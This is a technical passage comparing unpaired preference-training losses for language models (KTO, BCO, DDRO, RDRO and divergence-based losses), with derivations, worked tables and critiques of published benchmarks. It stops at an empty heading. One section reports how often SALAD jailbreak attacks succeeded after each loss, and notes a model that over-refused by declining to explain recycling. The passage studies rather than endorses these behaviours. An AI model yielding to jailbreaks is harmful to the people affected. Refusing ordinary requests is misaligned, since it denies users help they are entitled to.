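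Keeping a frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model as the reference model takes 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. TRL and *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* both support two common ways to avoid storing this copy during training.

A training script can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, then unload the reference model. It needs to store only two numbers per record, one for the correct pair and one for the mismatched pair. This works only if the mismatched pairs stay the same throughout training, which is another reason to keep the records in a fixed order.

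The other option is to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and, for some of the weight matrices, trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the adapter off recovers the original model, so one copy can serve as both policy and reference. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses this arrangement, with β = 0.1 and both label weights at 1. Hugging Face notes that adapters typically need a higher learning rate than full training.

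Developers who use adapters can change the reference model by accident. In Hugging Face's 2025 code, a developer who had trained an adapter with SFT could add a new one for KTO, and the code would first merge the old adapter into the weights, so the reference would be the SFT model, as intended. But if the developer continued training the old adapter, the reference, computed with that adapter switched off, would be the model from before SFT. The log-ratios would then start away from zero, and β would control the distance from the pre-SFT model rather than the SFT model.

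Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried training without a reference model, by assuming one that gives every response the same probability. With $\lambda_D=1.75$, this version scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, compared with 53.5 and 52.6 for standard KTO. It was also harder to tune, since changing $\lambda_D$ to 1.5 or 2 lowered both scores by several points.

### Reading the training logs

TRL logs the loss, the reference point (as "kl") and the average implicit reward for each label. When training starts from the reference model with both label weights at 1, the loss is 0.5 and the other values are zero. Hugging Face recommends watching the reward margin, which is the average implicit reward of desirable responses minus that of undesirable ones. A rising margin is supposed to show that the model is improving.

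The margin can also rise when training is going wrong. The table gives hypothetical values for two runs with β = 0.1 and equal numbers of each label. To keep the loss easy to calculate, every response has the average reward for its label.

| Logged value | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, desirable | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reward, undesirable | 0 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
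| kl (nats) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Both runs have the same margin, and the loss has fallen in both. But in run B the implicit rewards have dropped for both desirable and undesirable responses. Dividing the desirable reward of −0.6 by β gives a log-ratio of −6 nats, so the policy now makes the typical desirable response about 400 times less likely than the reference does. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the implicit reward to rise for desirable responses and fall for undesirable ones during training, so run B is failing on the desirable ones. The lost probability must have gone to other responses, and we can't tell from the dataset whether those are any good.

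When this happens, it makes sense to check first whether the undesirable examples have too much total weight, and then to try a lower learning rate. Good responses can lose probability even when the weights are balanced, because they share words and model parameters with bad ones. It also helps to read a few newly generated responses, since the logged rewards are all computed on stored text.

Training until the loss converges can over-optimize the model. To limit this, Lee and colleagues trained to convergence but used the best-performing checkpoint from just before that point.

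### Reported uses

When KTO launched, Ethayarajh announced 56 models called Archangel, meant for research comparing training methods. They came in seven sizes, from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and each size was trained with each of eight methods on three public datasets.

More recent reports come mostly from specialised research projects. Besides the maths training in Step-KTO and the query suggestions in ToolRec, *MR-Align* uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and the Arabic project uses it to teach culturally appropriate behaviour. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* adapts the loss to diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

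*Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) applies a modified KTO loss to text-to-speech. Standard KTO gives one label to an entire recording even if only one word sounds wrong, just as it gives one label to a maths solution with one wrong step. The modified version estimates how much each token contributes to the listener's judgement and weights it accordingly.

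Many of these projects started from pairs or from automatic checks, so they didn't use the thumbs-up clicks that motivated the method. Lee and colleagues also had pairs, and switched to DPO for most of their experiments after it consistently beat KTO in preliminary tests. But research papers are a poor guide to how common KTO is in commercial products, because a company that trains on its users' clicks has little reason to publish the loss it uses.

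## What other losses learn from unpaired labels?

The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the reward cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so it remains when a single response is labelled. KTO compares the response's log-ratio with an estimated KL divergence. Other losses for unpaired labels replace this estimate with a different quantity, and some are also designed to produce a different final policy.

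### A classifier in place of a comparison

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, uses the policy as a classifier. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the classifier's score, and the sigmoid turns it into the probability that the response is desirable. In its simplest form, the loss is the standard cross-entropy for two classes:

$$\text{desirable:}\quad -\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{undesirable:}\quad -\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)$$

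Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Take a pair of responses, and let $a$ be the implicit reward of the preferred one and $b$ minus the implicit reward of the other. Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the DPO loss for the pair is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big).$$

The classifier's loss, added up over the two responses, is

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big]=\log\big(1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)}\big).$$

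The second expression has two extra terms inside the logarithm, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$. Both are positive, so the classifier's loss is always larger.

Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one. DPO uses only the difference of 2, and its loss is 0.127. The classifier's loss is 0.049 for the preferred response and 1.313 for the rejected one, or 1.362 in total. Nearly all of it comes from the rejected response, which the classifier classifies as desirable because its reward is above zero. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but its rewards are too high for a threshold at zero.

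The bound is a weak guarantee. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the DPO loss is 0.693 and the classifier's loss is 1.386. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement in the DPO loss only once the classifier's loss has halved, which may never happen if people disagree about which responses are desirable. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound isn't the same as minimising the original loss. KTO has no such guarantee, because its loss for two responses can't exceed 2 with the default weights, while the DPO loss has no maximum.

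The theorem is also about pairs, so it applies to unpaired data only if we assume that each prompt could have received both a desirable and an undesirable response, and that the dataset contains only one of them.

### Shifting the threshold

BCO reduces the gap between the two losses by subtracting a constant δ from every implicit reward. The DPO loss doesn't change, because δ cancels in the difference, so the bound still holds. The extra terms inside the logarithm become

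$$e^{-(\hat r_w-\delta)}+e^{\hat r_l-\delta},$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred response and the other one. The product of these two terms doesn't depend on δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens when δ is the midpoint, $(\hat r_w+\hat r_l)/2$.

In the example, the midpoint is 2 and the shifted rewards are 1 and −1. Each response then adds 0.313 to the classifier's loss, which falls from 1.362 to 0.627. The DPO loss is 0.127.

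BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all desirable responses and that of all undesirable ones, because unpaired data has no individual pairs whose midpoint it could use. For stability, it keeps a moving average of δ over recent batches.

A single δ for the whole dataset doesn't always help. Suppose one prompt has responses with rewards 3 and 1, and another has responses with rewards −1 and −3. The midpoints are 2 and −2, but the average rewards for the two labels are 1 and −1, so δ is zero. Both pairs still have a classifier loss of 1.362, although the policy ranks both correctly. KTO's batch estimate has the same weakness, since it also applies one reference point to different prompts.

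Unlike KTO's reference point, δ can be negative. Jung and colleagues argue that this matters because successful training usually lowers the average log-ratio of the stored responses. If the reference policy has already learned to produce such responses, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the reverse KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference policy. A reference point that can't fall below zero then keeps the average too high. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, KTO's reference point dropped to zero early in training and stayed there.

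This is a fair criticism of the clamp, but Jung and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model on the same preferred responses that KTO then used as desirable examples. The KTO paper recommends omitting the estimate in that setup.

Because of the shift, however, BCO does little to correct a general fall in the probability of good responses. In the hypothetical run B from the discussion of training logs, desirable responses had an average reward of −0.6 and undesirable ones −2.1. With δ at the midpoint of −1.35, BCO pushes the desirable responses up and the undesirable ones down with equal strength. With δ at zero, the upward push would be about six times as strong as the downward one. DPO has a similar weakness because its loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

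The other difference from KTO is that BCO uses the log-sigmoid, so examples on the wrong side of the threshold keep their full influence. Jung and colleagues describe this as treating all examples equitably. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid lowered scores when they used it in KTO, but they kept KTO's reference point, so it may still work well with BCO's shift.

Jung and colleagues compared BCO and KTO on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with helpfulness ratings. They labelled a response desirable if its rating was 4 and undesirable if it was 3 or below. On AlpacaEval 2, BCO raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 20.9 to 28.6, while KTO raised it to 23.4. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BCO scored 30.5 and KTO 28.3, both below the model's score of 31.4 before training.

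These results may understate KTO's performance. Only 39% of the HelpSteer2 labels were desirable, and the paper states that the KTO runs corrected for this by setting $\lambda_U$ to 1.58. But $\lambda_U$ weights the undesirable examples, which were already the majority. If the description is accurate, the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples was 0.40, well below the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. The description may be a mistake, since giving the desirable examples a weight of 1.58 would have balanced the data.

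### When the labels come from different prompts

Splitting the DPO bound into separate averages over desirable and undesirable responses assumes that both kinds of label come from the same kinds of prompt, which is often false in a real product. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up clicks will be on writing and most of its thumbs-down clicks will be on code. A classifier can then separate many of the labels by topic without learning what makes a response to either kind of prompt good.

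The 2024 preprint of the BCO paper included a correction for this. It weights each undesirable example by an estimate of

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{desirable})}{p(x\mid\text{undesirable})},$$

the density ratio, which is how much more common the prompt is among desirable examples than among undesirable ones. We can estimate it by training a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone. If the dataset has equal numbers of each label, the ratio is the predicted probability of "desirable" divided by the predicted probability of "undesirable".

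| Kind of prompt | Desirable labels | Undesirable labels | Weight | Undesirable labels after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Code | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 200 |

After weighting, both labels have the same mix of topics. But the correction reduces the total weight of the complaints about code from 800 to 200, even though the model most needs to improve at code. Each of the 200 complaints about writing now counts four times, including any mistaken ones.

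The 2025 conference version by Jung and colleagues leaves out the reweighting. Its tests provide little evidence of how much the mismatch matters, because every training prompt comes with two responses.

### Aiming at the distribution of desirable responses

BCO's justification still relies on DPO, and so on the Bradley-Terry model. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) wanted a method that would work regardless of how people's preferences are structured. They required statistical consistency, meaning that the learned model converges to the true target as the amount of data grows.

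A method that assumes the Bradley-Terry model can fail this test, because the model cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the model's best fit is 50% for every comparison, however much data there is.

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) avoids the problem by choosing a target that involves no comparisons. The target is $p^+(y\mid x)$, the distribution of desirable responses to a prompt, and $p^-(y\mid x)$ is the corresponding distribution of undesirable ones. Higuchi and Suzuki assume that the reference policy wrote all the responses and that people marked a fixed share $t$ of them desirable, whatever the prompt:

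$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$$

The following table applies this to the three-response example, with invented approval rates that give an overall share of $t=0.6$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Share marked desirable | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | $p^-/p^+$ | $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.450 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
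| $y_3$ | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 8.50 | 0.25 |

The target is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by the response's approval rate and divided by $t$. This change is modest because no response can become more than $1/t$ times as likely, a log-ratio of at most 0.51 nats here. The target policy would still give the worst response 5% of the time, because people sometimes approve of it. The target policy is also the optimal RLHF policy when the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 1.

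Supervised fine-tuning on only the desirable responses is also consistent in this sense. It converges to the same target, $p^+$, without any assumption about preferences or about where the responses came from. DDRO adds a way to learn from the undesirable responses too, but this requires the assumption about the mixture.

DDRO works with the ratio $p^-/p^+$. Rearranging the mixture equation and putting the policy in place of $p^+$ gives an estimate of this ratio that the training software can compute:

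$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-t\right)$$

For $y_1$, a policy that matches the target gives $(0.5/0.75-0.6)/0.4=0.17$, as in the table. The loss is $\log(1+g_\theta)$ for a desirable response and $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ for an undesirable one. This is again the cross-entropy of a classifier, but the classifier's score is $-\log g_\theta$ instead of β times the log-ratio. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when $g_\theta$ equals the true ratio, which makes the policy equal to $p^+$.

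### A ratio without an upper limit

When Higuchi and Suzuki trained models with this loss, the gradients spiked suddenly. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes to the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which has no upper limit. If people approved of $y_3$ 0.1% of the time instead of 15%, its ratio would rise from 8.5 to about 1,300.

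The loss also has a problem when undesirable responses become more likely. If the policy makes an undesirable response $\rho$ times as likely as the reference does, the response's weight in the gradient is $\rho/(2-\rho)$ for $t=0.5$. This weight is 1 when training starts, 19 when $\rho$ is 1.9, and infinite when $\rho$ reaches 2. Beyond 2, the loss is undefined. A 200-token response reaches $\rho=2$ if each token becomes 0.35% more likely.

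Higuchi and Suzuki stopped the spikes by passing each example's loss through a log-sigmoid, which flattens large values. However, their proof of consistency covers the original loss, not the modified one they used in their experiments. They also added a KL penalty to the formula but left it out of the gradient, so, as Takahashi and colleagues point out, it had no effect on training.

Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), the method of Takahashi and colleagues, replaces the ratio with $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the last column of the table. This compares desirable responses with all responses instead of only the undesirable ones, so it can never exceed $1/\alpha$, where α is their symbol for the share of desirable responses. With $T$ for the log-ratio, the loss is

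$$\text{desirable:}\quad (1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})-T\qquad\qquad \text{undesirable:}\quad (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T}).$$

Its gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by $(1+\alpha)\sigma(T)-1$ for a desirable response and by $(1-\alpha)\sigma(T)$ for an undesirable one. Both factors stay between −1 and 1, so no single example can dominate an update as it can under the original DDRO loss.

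We can check the target directly. The same response may be desirable to some people and undesirable to others, so its total weight in the gradient is

$$p^+\big[(1+\alpha)\sigma(T)-1\big]+p^-(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(T)=(p^+ + \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\sigma(T)-p^+,$$

where the last step uses the mixture assumption. This is zero when $\sigma(T)=p^+/(p^++\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which means that $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The updates therefore balance when the policy equals $p^+$.

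At α = 0.5, the method differs considerably from KTO and BCO in the size and direction of its push on a response.

| Log-ratio (nats) | Desirable response | Undesirable response |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | up, 0.93 | down, 0.02 |
| 0 | up, 0.25 | down, 0.25 |
| 0.69 | none | down, 0.33 |
| 3 | down, 0.43 | down, 0.48 |

KTO and BCO never stop raising the probability of a desirable response, although the push fades. RDRO raises it only until the log-ratio reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, and lowers it above that point. At a log-ratio of 3 nats, where the policy makes a response about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, RDRO pushes a desirable response down nearly as hard as an undesirable one. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the distribution of approved responses, because the policy would be giving that response too much probability.

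### How much the guarantees are worth

Both papers measure error as the average squared difference between $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $p^+(y\mid x)$ over desirable responses. They prove that if the model can represent $p^+$, their bounds on this error shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset.

DDRO's bound is useless for real text because its constant contains $1/m_+^2$, where $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any response it can produce. If $p^+$ can produce a response as improbable as the earlier 200-token example, at about $6\times10^{-61}$, this factor alone is at least $10^{120}$. The bound is on a squared difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound would add no information until the dataset was impossibly large.

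RDRO's bound does not contain $m_+$, and Takahashi and colleagues rightly present this as a large improvement. But the bound's error measure is a poor guide to quality when every response is rare. If neither the policy nor the target gives any response a probability above one in a million, the squared difference between their probabilities is at most $10^{-12}$, even if the two never produce the same response. The constants in the proof are also finite only if the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays within fixed limits.

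The mixture assumption is a more practical concern. Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on data that came largely from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that predates both model families, so the reference policy can't have generated the responses. RDRO's loss would then train the model toward a policy that multiplies the reference's probability for each response by that response's approval rate in the dataset, divided by α. This is still a sensible target, but it isn't $p^+$.

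The assumption of a fixed approval rate rarely holds either, because some questions are harder than others. If the approval rate varies from prompt to prompt, desirable and undesirable labels come from different mixes of prompts, the problem BCO's reweighting was meant to solve. Takahashi and colleagues suggest estimating a separate α for each prompt with a small model. In their tests, RDRO's results didn't depend much on the value of α.

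The two papers reach opposite conclusions about KTO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length. The rows aren't comparable because the two teams used different judges.

| Test | Learning rate, KTO | Learning rate, DDRO | KTO | BCO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higuchi and Suzuki, LLaMA 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 66.4 | 51.1 | 52.8 | |
| Takahashi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, one response per prompt | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 | | 15.7 | 17.3 |
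| Takahashi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, two responses per prompt | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.9 | | 17.3 | 17.1 |

Higuchi and Suzuki write that KTO "slightly outperforms" DDRO on this benchmark, but KTO led by about 14 to 15 points on all four models they trained. DDRO did better on other tests, such as a truthfulness benchmark. Several of those tests are not very informative about the smaller models, which solved only 2 to 3% of the school maths problems.

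The learning rate could explain much of the reversal. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO with a learning rate ten times as high as DDRO's, while Takahashi and colleagues used the same low rate for every method. The balance of labels may have mattered too. The dataset with one response per prompt had 6,088 desirable and 9,644 undesirable examples. DDRO and RDRO average the two labels separately, which balances them. If Takahashi and colleagues left KTO's weights at their defaults, its weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples was 0.63, again below the recommended range.

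RDRO beat DDRO on the data with one response per prompt and roughly tied on the data with two responses. The margin on the one-response data was 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model over three training runs. RDRO's gradients were in fact larger than those of the log-sigmoid version of DDRO. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stability should instead mean avoiding explosions and not moving too far from the reference policy.

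*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) adapts a model to an individual user when some of the undesirable labels are wrong. It corrects the negative examples by subtracting a "positive bias". Such corrections usually treat the average loss on the undesirable pile as a weighted sum. If 30% of the responses in that pile are really desirable, its average loss is 0.3 times the average for desirable responses plus 0.7 times the average for truly undesirable ones. We can estimate the first average from the desirable pile, subtract 0.3 times that estimate, and divide the rest by 0.7 to get the average for truly undesirable responses. Someone has to supply the 30% figure, as with the mixture in DDRO.

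### Losses as measures of separation

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) present a general recipe in *f-GRPO & Beyond* that produces versions of both the BCO and KTO losses. The recipe builds on their earlier proof that many of these losses estimate how different the desirable and undesirable distributions are.

An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as the average of $f(P/Q)$ over samples from $Q$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The KL divergence is one example, with $f(t)=t\log t$. For any function $s$ that gives each response an allowed score,

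$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(s)]\;\le\; D_f(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $f^*$ is a second function derived from $f$, called its convex conjugate. The best possible score makes the two sides equal. We can therefore estimate the divergence by searching for the score that makes the left side as large as possible.

A training loss can be obtained by taking $P$ as the desirable examples and $Q$ as the undesirable ones, calculating the score from the implicit reward, and flipping the sign. The table below lists the resulting losses for four of the paper's divergences, omitting constants. The last column shows how often attacks from the SALAD safety benchmark succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training with each loss.

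| Divergence | Desirable | Undesirable | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ | $-\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)$ | 54% |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac12\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ | $\tfrac12\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$ | 39% |
| Pearson χ² | $-\hat r_\theta$ | $\hat r_\theta+\tfrac14\hat r_\theta^2$ | 16% |
| Reverse KL | $e^{-\hat r_\theta}$ | $\hat r_\theta$ | 9% |

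The first row is BCO's loss without the shift. The second is half of KTO's loss with the reference point fixed at zero and equal label weights. The sigmoid loss measures separation by total variation, which depends only on how much probability the two distributions don't share. It therefore approaches its minimum as each response's score goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on which distribution makes the response more likely. The log-sigmoid loss is lowest at a finite score, $\log(p^+/p^-)$, which preserves how strongly people approve of the response.

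In the earlier table of approval rates, that score is 1.79 for $y_1$, −0.81 for $y_2$ and −2.14 for $y_3$. A policy can't have these as its implicit rewards at β = 1, because its three probabilities would add up to 3.16. The loss without a shift therefore can't reach its minimum, and it no longer matches the divergence exactly. Subtracting a δ of −1.15 from the implicit rewards solves the problem for this prompt, and BCO's midpoint rule gives almost the same value, −1.14. This is another reason to use the shift, since the ideal δ is an estimate of $-\beta\log Z(x)$, which can't be determined from single responses.

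The recipe also generates new losses, and the losses in the last two rows did best in this test. Attacks succeeded 68% of the time after KTO and 45% after BCO. The Pearson loss pushes desirable responses up with constant strength, however likely they already are, and the reverse KL loss pushes undesirable ones down in the same way. Neither has the saturation that protects KTO from mislabelled examples, but that protection may matter less here because the dataset consisted of clear cases of compliance and refusal.

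A model can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests. One model that Haldar and colleagues trained with a standard reinforcement learning method refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. They checked that training preserved scores for knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, but those tests contain few requests that an overly cautious model would refuse. The ranking of the new losses also changed with model size. Among the direct methods, the Pearson loss had the best overall score at 7 billion parameters, and the reverse KL loss had the best at 1.5 billion. Haldar and colleagues say they did not set out to identify a single best divergence.

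Their main contribution is to extend the method to online training. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the loss treats those scoring above the average as desirable and those below as undesirable. Nobody needs to label the responses if the reward function is a program that checks maths answers.

### Fixing the reference point at zero

The simplest option is to use zero in place of a comparison, as Hugging Face's KTO trainer does in a loss called "apo_zero_unpaired". This loss is adapted from Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which uses pairs. It is the KTO loss with $z_0$ fixed at zero, the version that scored slightly lower than standard KTO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. Because this loss needs no mismatched pairs, the trainer skips the extra passes through both models, can process one example at a time and doesn't have to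 read the records in a fixed order.

Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write. The loss makes these responses more likely than they were under the reference policy, which would make the model worse if it could already write better ones. The same advice applies to standard KTO, which also raises the probability of every desirable response because its reference point changes only the size of the increase. A developer with a strong model and mediocre "desirable" examples should probably improve the labels before choosing between the two losses.

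The losses differ mainly in what they use where DPO has a second response.

| Loss | What replaces the second response | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing, since it has one | Two responses to each prompt |
| Richemond and colleagues' loss | A prediction of $\beta\log Z(x)$ | A second model |
| KTO | The average log-ratio of mismatched pairs, or zero if that is negative | Extra passes through both models, and at least two examples per batch |
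| BCO | The midpoint between the average rewards of the two labels | A moving average |
| DDRO | The ratio of undesirable to desirable probability | A known share of desirable responses, all written by the reference policy |
| RDRO | The ratio of desirable to overall probability | The same assumptions as DDRO |
| Haldar and colleagues' losses | Zero | A choice of divergence |
| Unpaired APO-zero | Zero | Nothing further |

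## Do single labels work as well as comparisons?

The first experiments with KTO, in 2024, suggested that single labels work better than comparisons. Most later experiments found that KTO and DPO perform about equally well or that DPO is slightly better. Nearly all of them take a dataset of pairs, train DPO on the pairs, and split the same pairs into desirable and undesirable responses for KTO. This tests whether the loss has to be computed on both responses together, but not whether a thumbs-up click is as useful as a comparison, because a "desirable" label in these datasets means that the response was preferred to another one.

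### The first results

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two losses on four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained the models on a combination of three public datasets of comparisons, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 judged whether each model's responses were better than those SFT would have used as examples.

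After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, with statistically significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. KTO's clearest wins came when SFT was skipped, which few developers do and which made DPO's responses long and rambling.

In the same experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested another method that does not need pairs. They adapted PPO to train on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did much worse. However, matching DPO was easy on models of up to 7 billion parameters, because further training after SFT barely improved them with any of the methods compared.

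The most widely quoted results come from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback with each loss. They also trained it with KTO on only one response from each pair.

| Test | Before training | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
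| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's lead over DPO averages 3.8 points, and more than half of it comes from GSM8K. If the GSM8K test had 200 questions, as seems likely from the scores, KTO's 13.5-point lead there is about 2.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. On TydiQA, KTO trailed DPO by 5.3 points, but the KTO version with half the data was slightly ahead of DPO, so scores on that test may vary by several points from run to run.

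The DPO column is odd because training on tens of thousands of comparisons raised the average score by just 0.2 points. This suggests that DPO barely changed the model.

### Did the shared settings favour one method?

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method in these experiments with DPO's default learning rate. They report that the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO, so by their account the shared rate put KTO at a disadvantage.

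But the default rate may have been wrong for DPO too. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) lists scores from an earlier study by Meng and colleagues. In nearly the same setup, they fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on UltraChat and then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.2 to 12.5. The DPO model of Ethayarajh and colleagues rose from 6.4 to only 7.8, while their KTO model reached 12.5. KTO's lead on open-ended instructions was therefore probably due to tuning.

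KTO's lead in maths is harder to dismiss, and may well come from its loss. In the results Zhang and colleagues list, DPO lowered the same Mistral model's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 21.8, even though it doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The GSM8K scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but in both, DPO on this dataset did little or nothing to improve maths.

The number of updates may also have differed. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a batch size of 32 throughout and counted a pair as one example for DPO but as two for KTO, so KTO would take twice as many steps in one pass over the data. The extra steps can't be the whole explanation, because the version of KTO with one response per prompt would take the same number of steps as DPO, and it still scored 50.0 on GSM8K.

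Jung and colleagues soon obtained a less favourable result for KTO. In the 2024 preprint of their BCO paper, they trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both datasets contain pairs, so the desirable and undesirable labels came from the same prompts. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate over the SFT model only about half as much as DPO did. They mention no such shortfall on UltraFeedback.

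They too used the same settings for every method, so a low learning rate may have hurt KTO. They had already fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses, which tends to push KTO's reference point to zero.

Their other results indicate that single labels weren't the problem. A plain classifier loss on the same labels also did worse than DPO, but adding BCO's shift improved performance markedly, and the shifted loss beat DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback. KTO and both classifier losses used the same split pairs, so the differences in their results must come from the losses or from how well the shared settings suited each one.

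### Taking the pairs apart

KTO might benefit from paired data even though its loss never compares the two responses. When it trains on both responses in every pair, each prompt has exactly one desirable and one undesirable response, so the model can't separate the labels by topic. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this possibility by discarding data.

One experiment with Llama-7B removed up to 90% of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones. For every 1,000 original pairs, that leaves 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable responses, or 45% less data. The remaining desirable responses were given a weight of 13.33 to compensate. The resulting model still beat the one trained with DPO on the full dataset. This shows that KTO tolerates a severe imbalance, although DPO was easy to beat at this size.

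Another test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people independently wrote several responses to each prompt. Keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those in the dataset.

| Training | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.0% | ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% | ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% | ± 3.6 |

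Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO with one response per prompt "still outperforms" DPO. The 3.1-point lead is about the size of its standard error, so it is safer to say that KTO did no worse with 28% of the data. This is still useful for anyone without paired data.

In these experiments, the researchers removed the second response from the training data, but the label still depends on a comparison because an annotator or automatic judge had already ranked the remaining response against others. A user who clicks thumbs-down sees no alternative, and may be reacting to a difficult question that no response would have answered well.

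In their Humanline study, Liu and colleagues needed single labels for responses that a reward model had already scored. They took the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt and labeled the best desirable and the worst undesirable. They found that this worked better than labeling a response desirable if its score exceeded one threshold and undesirable if it fell below another, but they give no figures for the difference. A likely reason is that with fixed thresholds, most responses to an easy prompt would be labeled desirable and most responses to a hard one undesirable, so the labels would partly reflect the prompt. If so, comparisons were useful for creating the labels even though the loss didn't require them.

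### What human judges preferred

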